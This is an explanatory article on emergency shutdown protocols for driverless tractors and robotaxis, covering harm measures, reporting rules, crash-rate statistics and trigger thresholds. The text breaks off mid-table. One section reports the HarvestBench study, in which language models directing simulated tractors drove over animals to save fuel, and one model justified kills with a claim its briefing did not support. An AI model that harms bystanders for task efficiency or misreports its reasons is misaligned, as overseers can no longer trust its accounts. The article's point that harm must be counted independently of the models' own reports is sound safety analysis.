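# Emergency shutdown of AI-operated farms and vehicles: harm thresholds, safe stopping and return to human control

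## What a shutdown protocol does and which machines it covers

An emergency shutdown protocol for an AI-operated machine sets out in advance when the machine must stop, how it should stop and who takes charge of it afterwards. These rules matter most for machines with nobody at the controls, which by late 2026 include some tractors and several thousand taxis. No single protocol covers all these machines. Standards bodies, regulators and manufacturers have each written parts of one, and anyone who needs a complete protocol has to combine them.

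John Deere's 9RX tractor can till a field with nobody aboard, so a farm worker could walk into its path with no driver there to stop it. According to AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), the farmer drives the tractor into a field already on the system's map, sets up the tillage tool and leaves. A guidance system keeps the tractor on its line, and 16 cameras cover the ground around it. If the software finds an obstacle in the images, the tractor stops, and John Deere alerts the farmer by phone, with live video. The farmer may be hauling grain or asleep by then, since Deere promotes the machine partly for overnight tillage.

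The other case is a driverless taxi that reaches a stretch of road its software cannot handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction site as its example. The car calls a remote operator, who guides it through the site and then returns control to the software. If the data link drops halfway through, the operator can no longer steer, and the software is in a place it was not designed for. The car might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

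Much of the trouble with a driverless taxi begins when it stops, whereas a stopped tractor rarely has anything behind it. When Deere launched its first driverless model, Robotics 24/7 quoted a company representative as saying, "we don't need to worry about getting rear-ended when it stops."

### From measurement to restart

The tractor and the taxi nevertheless need the same chain of steps, and so does a greenhouse.

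1. **Measure.** Sensors or records supply a figure that bears on harm, such as the distance to a person, the temperature in a barn or the number of collisions per million miles.
2. **Compare.** Software or a person checks the figure against a threshold. A measurement that reaches the threshold becomes a trigger, the event that starts a shutdown.
3. **Stop.** The machine breaks off whatever is doing the harm.
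4. **Reach a safe state.** This is a state in which the machine or process poses no unreasonable risk. It need not be standstill: in a closed barn full of pigs, the fans have to keep turning.
5. **Hand over.** A person takes charge, knows it, and has the means to act.
6. **Investigate.** Someone finds out what set off the stop and whether it was warranted.
7. **Resume.** Someone with the authority to do so lets the machine run again, perhaps under tighter limits.

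A tractor can go through all seven in under half a minute. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* explains that Deere's first driverless model stopped for any unknown object in the area its cameras covered. Several people then checked the images independently before anyone contacted the farmer. If they all agreed that nothing was there, they restarted the tractor. The process took about 23 seconds.

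Deere needed such a procedure because its tractors often stop for no good reason. The company builds them to halt for anything the software cannot identify. AIwire's *John Deere Brings Autonomous Driving to Farm Tractors* (2022) gives the example of pieces of a billboard that have blown into a field, which no training set is likely to contain. This cautious rule causes false stops, meaning shutdowns when no unacceptable harm was occurring or about to occur. Willy Pell, who runs Deere's subsidiary Blue River Technology, recalled in Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025) that a moth could halt a 40,000-pound tractor at night when the lights were on, because nobody had thought to train the software on insects.

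### Who acts, and how fast

The machine's own stopping system acts within milliseconds to seconds, and it is the only layer of the protocol fast enough to respond when a worker steps out in front of a tractor. On Deere's 2022 tractor, a neural network classified every pixel of an image in about 100 milliseconds, according to AIwire. The computer that ordered the stop was on board, a Deere manager said in DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (2023), so no signal had to leave the field. The second-generation system detects obstacles at 24 metres, up from 16, and Deere has used some of that extra range to let the new tractors drive 40% faster.

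A human operator takes seconds at best, and often minutes, to respond. Early in 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist their driverless vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, wrote that the average time between a car's request and a person's answer is "a matter of seconds". It had about 70 people on duty at any moment to help a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, which is enough only while few cars request help at once.

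Even when a human responds within seconds, the road can stay blocked for much longer. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* describes a woman who sat behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes before she called the police. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, puts the average time to resolve a robotaxi blockage at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. Plans that rely on human intervention should allow for the time it takes to clear the road.

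The fleet owner and the regulator act over hours to weeks. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its service there on a day of heavy rain in November 2026, after cars had stopped in flooded streets and blocked traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had acted against the company a day earlier over different incidents. According to СЕГА's Bulgarian report *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone on 5 November, and on 6 November another Waymo tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway. Within two weeks the department had barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended paid freeway trips in every market.

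The department said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and it pointed to similar incidents in May. Finding such a pattern requires records from many cars, not just one car's sensors, so a protocol needs the slow layer even when the fast ones work. The slow layer can also be dangerous, because a fleet that halts all at once, as robotaxis did in Wuhan, can block traffic across a city.

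### What AI operates in late 2026

Driverless farm work began with tillage, which is still the most common job on offer. Deere sells a camera kit for existing tractors. AGCO also has a retrofit kit, which won an engineering prize (AGCO, *OutRun™*, 2026), and an earlier AGCO system drives the grain carts that collect the harvest from combines. Kubota has a narrow tractor for vineyards (Power Progress, *Kubota unveils autonomous solution, concept robot*, 2026). Treasury Wine Estates has used it to mow and to cultivate under the vines.

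Driverless machines now also plant crops. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) profiles Quint Pottinger of Kentucky, who uses a small tractor with a driverless kit to plant his 2,000 acres of row crops. Fleets are still small. U.S. Sugar describes its Florida fleet as the largest commercial use of autonomous tractors in the American sugar industry, and it has five machines, according to *Sugar producer deploys autonomous tractor fleet* (Power Progress, 2026). They run day and night, and one person at a central station oversees several of them. The company expects to extend the technology across 255,000 acres over the next decade.

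Manufacturers disagree about how far farm automation will go. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* summarises an industry study by the technology firm Hexagon, in which one contributor expects mostly autonomous machinery to begin appearing in dealerships within five to ten years, while another thinks fully autonomous farms may be several decades off. The study's nearer-term prediction is that farmers will drive to the field and then switch the automation on. Mobile coverage in the countryside is also poor, according to the study, so machines have to remain safe when the connection fails. A shutdown protocol that relies on an alert to the farmer's phone fails wherever the phone has no signal.

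Besides tractors, automated farms use drones that spray crops, small robots that weed between the rows, and milking robots that attach the cups to each cow without a person present. Other systems regulate the air in barns and greenhouses or open and close irrigation valves. Switching off these controllers can be the wrong response, because animals and plants depend from hour to hour on the air and water they regulate.

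Road vehicles are further along, at least in numbers. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo had roughly 4,000 robotaxis in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Aurora's trucks carry freight with no one at the wheel. Some private cars also drive themselves under certain conditions while the owner sits ready to take over.

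### Who has to take over

Engineers classify road vehicles using the six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels depend on the roles that the design assigns to the human user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. For a shutdown protocol, the levels matter mainly because they specify who must act when the driving system cannot continue.

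Up to level 2, a person drives the whole time, with help, and must watch the road. From level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that does the entire driving task while it is switched on. At level 3, according to *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the system drives but the person must be available to take over on request. Safe Autonomy (2021), a blog on vehicle safety, explains that the person does not have to spot hazards the system has missed, although this is commonly misunderstood. However, the person must bring the car to safety if equipment or software fails. At level 4, the system needs no human driver within a limited area, and level 5 would remove that limit.

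Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* more plainly distinguishes trips on which you will need to drive, if prompted, to stay safe from those on which you will need to drive only to reach your destination. A driver who sleeps through the first kind of trip is in danger, while one who sleeps through the second will only be late.

The limits at levels 3 and 4 define the operating domain, which is the range of places, weather, times of day and traffic that the designers built the system for. Standards use the term "operational design domain". The construction site in the robotaxi case lies outside this domain.

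Farm machinery has no equivalent of the SAE levels. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the international safety standard for automated farm machines, does not use them, on the grounds that farm machines and their functions vary too much for a level to determine what protection each one needs. It refers instead to partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous functions, sets general principles for all of them, and leaves the details to standards for individual types of machine. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a level number who must step in when a tractor stops.

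When nobody is aboard, the person who steps in is usually somewhere else. In remote assistance, that person gives information or advice while the automated driving system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Aurora's staff can only advise. Tesla told Senator Markey that its operators may drive a robotaxi directly as a last resort, once it has slowed to 2 mph or less, and then at no more than 10 mph. Waymo ruled out remote driving but disclosed a tool that staff could use to prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

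The software does not always refuse bad advice from remote assistants, although the companies stress that it can. Such advice can put a car in the wrong place about as effectively as direct steering can. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant had supplied wrong information.

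### Stopped, safe and under control

When a trip cannot continue, an automated vehicle is supposed to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. SAE defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash; United Nations rules of 2026 call it a "mitigated risk condition". The driving that gets the vehicle there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. Brettin and colleagues point out that "minimal" in either term means only that the vehicle has aimed for the lowest risk it could reach, which may still be too high. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged the stop unsafe under their assumptions.

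An incident in San Diego shows that stopping, reaching safety and returning to human control can happen at different times. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* (2026) dates it to 17 November 2026. A Waymo stopped on a rail crossing and the barriers came down around it, leaving it in danger on the tracks. Two passengers got out, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian report that draws on local television. The empty car then got out of danger by reversing through the lowered barrier, smashing its own rear window. No one was hurt. The car came under human control only later, when a Waymo employee arrived and drove it away.

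The tractor in the night field has a different problem. It has stopped for the worker and poses no danger while it stands still. But if the alert goes to a phone beside a sleeping farmer, no one on the farm is in charge of the tractor, and the worker in front of it can't tell whether it is about to start again.

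## Deciding what counts as harm and how to measure it

In November 2026, three Waymos entered a freeway construction zone without hitting anything or injuring anyone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. A protocol limited to injuries and damage would not have counted that night's events as harm. Anyone writing a protocol therefore has to decide in advance which events count as harm and what evidence would show each one.

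### A working list of harms

| Harm | What would show it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or death | Impact and airbag sensors, video; later, hospital, police or employer's records | The impact at once, its severity in hours or days |
| Property damage | Impact sensor, inspection, insurance claim | Seconds to weeks |
| Near miss | Logs of hard braking and of distance to people; reports from workers or police | Seconds if the machine logs it, otherwise days |
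| Blocked road or emergency vehicle | Position log of a car standing in a live lane; calls from police or fire crews | Minutes |
| Crop loss | Position and depth of the tool, aerial images, a walk through the field, yield | Hours to a whole season |
| Chemical drift | Wind speed and nozzle pressure; later, leaf damage next door and residue tests | The risk at once, the damage in one to three weeks |
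| Harm to livestock | Barn temperature and gas sensors, water intake, milk yield, inspection | Minutes if the air fails, days for lameness or disease |
| Harm to wildlife | Thermal camera ahead of the machine; a search for carcasses behind it | Seconds before, hours after |

Some of these harms appear too late to stop the machine that caused them. A sprayer whose herbicide blows onto a neighbour's vines can finish the field, and several more, before the first leaf curls. The protocol therefore has to use an earlier measure, such as wind speed. Because wind speed indicates only the risk of harm, somebody still has to inspect the vines afterwards to find out whether the wind limit prevented damage.

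Other harms do not damage the machine. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes a July 2026 letter in which NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. If a stationary taxi delays an ambulance by four minutes, the taxi's impact sensors will record nothing. The delay will appear in the ambulance service's log, so the taxi operator needs a way to get that information quickly.

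The list should also specify which animals count, including whether wild animals do. A farmer will soon notice a missing calf, but nobody counts the young hares in a hayfield, so their deaths can go unrecorded.

### What regulators already count

Companies report US crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A crash can count even if the automated vehicle touches nothing, for example if its braking allegedly contributed to a collision between two other cars. The system must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash, so a crash still counts if the software hands back control two seconds before impact.

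The company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, a vehicle needed towing, or any vehicle involved struck a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that figure, a crash counts only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The company must therefore report a robotaxi that backs into a bollard and does $300 of damage, but not one that suffers the same damage when another car hits it. For level 2 cars, only crashes that meet the five-day criteria count, and a tow-away alone does not qualify.

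NHTSA used to require reports of the most serious incidents within one day. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency relaxed the deadline partly because its staff often did not follow up for several days. Reports on that schedule can expose a defect in a fleet, but they come far too late to stop an individual car.

The federal order does not cover near misses or blocked roads unless a crash results. California now collects some data on both. Its DMV requires companies to report "vehicle immobilizations" of driverless cars, the closest measure of blocked roads in any of these rules. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that manual intervention in these cases includes a person driving the car, or a remote driver supporting a vehicle that has no controls.

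The state also requires reports of hard braking during testing on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) and decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Braking just above 5 m/s² has to last about 0.6 seconds to count, because half a second at that rate slows the car by only 2.5 metres per second. The rule doesn't cover commercial service, where most of the driving happens.

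California has also stopped requiring companies to report every "disengagement", meaning every time the automated mode went off during testing, even as a precaution. The department concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. The change no longer penalises cautious test drivers, but it leaves the company to judge whether there was a malfunction.

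The United Nations rules of 2026, UN Regulation 185, rely more on reports from vehicles in service and on manufacturers' safety management than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. One reportable occurrence is a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition (a stable stop). But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise that item, notes that the text requires no report when a vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place.

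The EU's AI Act covers the broadest range of harms. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Severe chemical drift could qualify under this definition, but not under any of the road rules.

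The robotaxi that stopped on the San Diego rail crossing would be classified differently under different rules. Under the federal order, the event is a crash because the car did damage when it reversed through the barrier, and the cost of that damage is irrelevant because no other vehicle was involved. California would probably also count an immobilization, because an employee had to drive the car away. Under the UN wording, a stable stop on the rails would not be a failure to stop. The event appears not to meet the EU threshold of serious harm. If the car had backed out without touching the barrier, the federal order would not have required a report, even though the car had stopped on the tracks with two passengers inside.

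### Dividing by the miles

Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) cites the state's crash dashboard, which recorded 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in California in 2026 by 19 November. Waymo's vehicles were in 536 of them, or 94%. These counts mean little without exposure, the amount of driving over which the crashes happened. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that companies do not have to give the agency their mileage or fleet size. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so a rough crash rate can be calculated for its vehicles, but the other 36 crashes might reflect a better record than Waymo's or a much worse one.

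By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 149.5 million driverless miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, against 91.4 million at the end of 2025. That makes 58.1 million in six months. Between April and June the cars covered 30.6 million. If they kept up that pace for the 142 days to 19 November, they added about 48 million more:

536 crashes ÷ (58 + 48) million miles ≈ 5 crashes per million miles

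The true rate is probably lower. Waymo's fleet has been growing, so it has likely driven more miles than this estimate assumes. The state's count may also include crashes of cars with a test driver aboard, whose miles are missing from the total. Most of these crashes were minor. Across five metropolitan areas, Waymo had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles to June 2026. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

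Raw counts are especially misleading for a growing fleet. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US automated vehicles had about 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025, while the miles driven grew about 3.3 times. The number of incidents therefore almost doubled even though the driving got safer. The mileage is a guess, scaled up from Waymo's milestones and its assumed market share, but the Los Angeles Times describes the same pattern in Los Angeles. A protocol triggered by the monthly count could shut down a fleet because it was driving more miles, even if its incident rate was falling.

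The miles used to calculate a crash rate also have to come from the same place as the crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million miles by dividing incidents from several jurisdictions by California miles alone, a mismatch the paper notes.

When a harm is rare, a clean record is weak evidence of safety unless it covers a great deal of exposure. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers in the area have 0.22 per million miles, which would give about 1.9 over that distance. If such crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time (e^−1.9). In Los Angeles, the expected number at the human rate is about ten, so such a fleet would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of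 having none.

### Compared with which human?

Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance. Any such comparison depends on the human baseline, which varies widely between cities. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would have less than half the human rate in San Francisco but about one and a half times the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo sensibly weights its benchmarks towards the districts where its cars drive most, but they exclude freeways, so the 82% figure doesn't address the DMV's complaint about freeway construction zones.

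The baseline is also an average of all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A baseline of only sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but Waymo explains that their crash rate is hard to calculate because there is no easy way to establish how many miles they drive.

Under-reporting also distorts the comparison, because people conceal or ignore many of their crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. The company's September claim that at least 841 people had avoided injury, which assumes one injured person per prevented crash,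 would drop to roughly 510. The uncorrected figures still show Waymo's cars injuring fewer people, but the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the estimate of unreported crashes.

Companies, by contrast, report very minor crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. The California figure of about five crashes per million miles is therefore not comparable to the US average of roughly 2.1, which counts only police-reported crashes.

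After this filtering, IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, the latter close to Waymo's own figure. The result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. This is the best independent evidence so far, though its data end in 2024. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

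Some crashes involving automation also go unreported. Private owners drive most level 2 cars, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company whose cars transmit detailed data can look worse than a rival because it knows about more of its crashes. Comparing two makes of tractor is likely to raise the same problem.

### Was it the machine's fault?

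NHTSA's order counts any qualifying crash with the system on, regardless of fault. Waymo also ignores fault when it counts crashes. Of its injury crashes to June 2026, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, roughly half the total. Only a recording of the seconds before impact can distinguish a crash in which a distracted driver hit a robotaxi that had stopped correctly at a red light from one in which the robotaxi braked for no reason.

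When an automated vehicle does something wrong, its software may not be the cause. A remote assistant's mistake contributed to a Waymo passing a stopped school bus, and spray from a driverless sprayer may drift because the farmer fitted the wrong nozzles. An operator can stop the machine before anyone knows the cause, but restarting it safely depends on finding the cause, since a software fix won't help if the nozzles are at fault.

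### Farms have fewer numbers

The federal order applies to crashes on public roads involving vehicles built mainly for those roads. It mentions tractors only to class the people riding on them as vulnerable road users. It therefore requires a report to NHTSA within five days if a robotaxi hits a farmer on a tractor, but no report if a driverless tractor hits a farm worker in a field.

Workplace law covers part of the gap. American employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours if a worker dies in a work accident, and within 24 if one is hospitalized. But Congress has long barred the agency from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees. There appears to be no published injury rate for automated farm machines, and no public total of their operating hours from which to calculate one. Crop loss and drift would not count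 under any of the rules above unless they were serious enough to meet the EU definition.

A farm therefore has to keep its own figures, in hours or hectares where a taxi company uses miles, and injury counts alone will reveal very little about safety. If U.S. Sugar's five autonomous tractors ran every hour of the year, they would work 43,800 hours. By a common rule of thumb, after N hours with no events, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/N. Even a full year without injuries would therefore rule out only rates above one injury per 14,600 hours, or about one every seven years for a full-time tractor driver.

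Near misses happen much more often than injuries, so they are the more useful measure for a small fleet. But nobody has shown how many near misses with a driverless tractor correspond to one injury.

### Keeping the count outside the system

Farm machines may eventually take instructions from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how such models treat animals that get in the way of a harvest. Each of nine models directed two simulated tractors on a grid-shaped farm, while an autopilot steered. Whenever an obstacle lay ahead, the tractor stopped and the model had to choose whether to drive on, swerve or leave the pasture.

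Driving over an animal or a hay bale used no extra fuel. Swerving usually used two units, though in about a fifth of cases it used none, and every tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. Hitting a rock used ten units. The rocks were included to check whether the models could account for fuel use, and all nine models avoided nearly every rock.

Over 7,201 decisions the models behaved very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over the animal in 0.4% of its encounters and GPT-4o mini in 98.8%. All nine killed wild animals more often than farm animals. These results come from a prompt that told the models they would be scored on deliveries, teamwork and their "morality", which it left undefined. When the researchers took morality out of the prompt, the kill rate rose above 84% in all six reasoning models they could compare, and reached 100% in three of them. (They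 left out a seventh, Claude Sonnet 5, because its reasoning had not been working in that run.)

Even when the prompt mentioned morality, small changes to it affected how often the models killed animals. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, raised Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both models' kill rates fell below 1%.

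Differences in exposure also complicate this experiment. A model that spares a pig may encounter the same pig on its next trip, so the models that spared pigs more often had 24 to 30 encounters per shift, while the others had only five or six. When Brazilek and colleagues excluded repeat encounters, no model's rate changed by more than 5.5 percentage points.

These percentages are a poor basis for predicting how real tractors would behave. They come from a text game whose rules stated that the tractor flattened animals "for free", and whose autopilot was set to choose routes with obstacles. Deere's tractors halt, with no language model to weigh the animal against the fuel. Comparing the prompts is more informative, because the instructions changed while the farm and the animals stayed the same.

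The harvest figures matter most for anyone designing a shutdown protocol, because a farmer who looked only at them could hardly have told apart two crews that killed very different numbers of animals. Including corn taken from a neighbour's field, Claude Haiku 4.5's crew harvested an average of 9.3 crops per shift and Mistral Small's harvested 9.2. Haiku's crew killed 0.8 animals per shift, while Mistral Small's killed 5.3. The models' messages would not have helped the farmer much either. Terra killed three boars in all and justified it by writing "boar is safe to pass per briefing", although the briefing did not mention boars.

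Brazilek and colleagues knew the real totals because the game counted the dead animals independently of what the models wrote. A working farm needs a similar independent check, such as a camera whose recordings the driving software cannot edit, or a person who walks the field after the tractor has gone. In California, police officers provide one such check by issuing a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but the crash reports come from the companies that run the cars.

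## Setting the threshold that triggers a shutdown

Once a farm or fleet has a reliable count of harm, someone must decide how much harm should trigger a shutdown. A threshold that is too low leaves machines idle for no reason, but a faulty machine will keep running while the evidence builds up if the threshold is too high.

### Four kinds of trigger

A single grave event, such as a tractor hitting a worker, is the easiest trigger to define. It needs no statistics, and it suits harms so severe that nobody would want to wait for a second case. For more common harms, a single-event trigger would keep a large fleet shut down most of the time. For example, a taxi fleet might drive 2 million miles a month with an accepted rate of one injury crash per million miles. Even if the fleet meets that rate exactly, it will have at least one injury crash in 86% of months.

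A harm rate suits that fleet better because it can reveal a pattern no single crash would show. But measuring it takes a lot of driving, and it rises only after people have been hurt.

Warning signs come earlier and more often than harm does. They include near misses, hard braking, and wind above a set speed while a sprayer is working. *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022) describes a small electric tractor from the Californian company Monarch with a sensor that measures the machine's tilt, warns the operator of ground that could roll it, and shuts the tractor off before it tips. Tilt is a good warning sign because the physics of a rollover is well understood. Other signs are much less closely tied to harm, which is why California stopped collecting reports of every disengagement.

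The fourth kind of trigger is departure from the operating domain, which requires no harm. Monarch's tractor stops if it loses its satellite position or if the weather blinds its sensors. California's DMV reasoned similarly in its "imminent hazard" finding against Waymo. This trigger works only if the machine, or someone watching it, can detect that it has left its domain, so software will not stop for a construction zone it fails to recognise.

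Most machines need more than one kind of shutdown threshold. The GUSS orchard sprayer pauses within 30 feet of a special vest that supervisors wear, according to Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*. If its bumper touches something, the engine shuts off and the brakes lock. A person without the vest has to rely on the sprayer's laser sensors or its bumper.

### The cost of a false stop and of a late one

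Suppose a false stop costs F, and failing to stop when harm is coming costs L. If p is the probability that the harm is real, stopping is the cheaper choice whenever

p × L > (1 − p) × F, that is, p > F ÷ (F + L).

For a tractor that detects something unusual, F is tiny. If a short pause costs $1 and a serious injury costs $5 million (both figures are invented), the tractor should stop for anything with more than a one in 5 million chance of being a person, which is roughly the reasoning behind a tractor that stops for moths.

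The sum leaves out how false stops affect people. A farmer woken by four false alarms may restart the tractor the fifth time without looking at the video. F then includes some chance of a real accident later, which grows with every false alarm.

F is large for a taxi fleet, and part of it is measured in injuries, because passengers still have to travel. If human drivers took over all 2 million monthly miles, they would have about 7.5 injury crashes a month at Waymo's benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles. The fleet has two at its accepted rate and would have six if that rate tripled. On these figures, shutting down the fleet would lead to more injury crashes that month even if its crash rate had tripled.

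This is a good reason to look for a response between doing nothing and parking every car. It doesn't justify carrying on as before, because a tripled crash rate suggests that something has broken, and the problem may still be getting worse. The extra crashes may also hurt people who never chose to ride, such as pedestrians.

### Warn, slow, restrict, stop

Monarch's tractor had graded responses built in. In August 2021 Cal/OSHA, California's workplace-safety agency, let the company test three driverless tractors in two vineyards, and the permit set out what each tractor had to do as it came closer to a person:

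| Distance to the person | Required response |
|---|---|
| 16 to 33 feet, in the direction of travel | Sound and light warning |
| 7 to 16 feet, in any direction | Brake to slow down |
| Before anyone is within 7 feet | Full stop |

The permit also capped the speed at 3.1 mph, or about 4.5 feet per second. A tractor at that speed takes nearly four seconds to cross the warning zone, which gives a worker time to step aside. If it failed to brake, it would cross the slowing zone in two seconds, or in about one if the worker were walking towards it. The permit required the operator on site to stop the tractor by remote control in that case, but two seconds is very little time for someone watching a video feed. These distances also depend on the low speed, because a tractor going twice as fast needs about four times the distance to brake.

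A fleet can vary the degree of its response by restricting where, when or how fast its vehicles drive. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that the state's DMV gained the power in 2026 to impose targeted restrictions when public safety requires them. When the department barred Waymo from the freeways, its taxis kept running on city streets.

The threshold for resuming should be stricter than the threshold for stopping. If a tractor stops when a worker is 7 feet away and may restart at 7 feet 1 inch, a small error in the distance estimate can restart it beside someone who has not moved. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats have one for the same reason.

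Besides a greater distance, Monarch's permit required a check before the tractor could move after an emergency stop. The remote operator had to speak to someone at the tractor to make sure that nobody was in danger of being run over. If the operator saw a safety function fail, the tractor had to stay put until someone had checked it and made any repairs.

The gap matters even more for a fleet, because a parked fleet has no crashes. If the rule is to stop at six crashes a month and resume below six, the fleet will qualify to resume after a month in the depot, even if nobody has fixed the fault.

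### A worked example for a fleet

The taxi fleet with 2 million miles a month expects two injury crashes, but chance alone will give it none in some months and four or five in others. Suppose the operator decides to stop the fleet in any month with six or more. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of a false stop in a given month is

1 − e^−2 × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) = 1 − 0.983 ≈ 1.7%.

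Over a year that becomes 1 − 0.9834^12, or about 18%. Now suppose that a bad software update triples the true rate, so that the fleet expects six crashes a month. The chance that the rule catches it in a given month is

1 − e^−6 × (1 + 6 + 6²/2! + 6³/3! + 6⁴/4! + 6⁵/5!) = 1 − 0.446 ≈ 55%.

So the rule misses a tripled rate in nearly half of all months. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A threshold of five crashes would catch the tripled rate in 71% of months but stop a healthy fleet in almost half of all years. A threshold of seven would rarely stop a healthy fleet but would catch the tripled rate in only 39% of months.

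The rule's weakness is that the crash count resets to zero on the first of each month. A fleet could have five crashes in each of January, February and March without triggering the rule. At the accepted rate, the probability of 15 or more crashes in three months is about one in 700.

A sequential test keeps the earlier evidence. If the fleet has had n crashes in m million miles, that record is

3ⁿ × e^(−2m)

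times as likely at the tripled rate as at the accepted one. Each crash therefore triples the odds that the rate has tripled, while each million miles driven divides them by e², or about 7.4. On a logarithmic scale a crash adds 1.1 and a million miles takes away 2, so one crash cancels out roughly half a million miles.

With a little rounding, this becomes a score that anyone can keep on paper. Each week, in which the fleet drives half a million miles, the operator adds one point per crash and subtracts one point. The score never goes below zero, since otherwise a good year would build up credit that could hide a new fault. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. It also allows a graded response:

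| Trigger | Response | Healthy fleet triggers it about once every | Fleet with a tripled rate triggers it after, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
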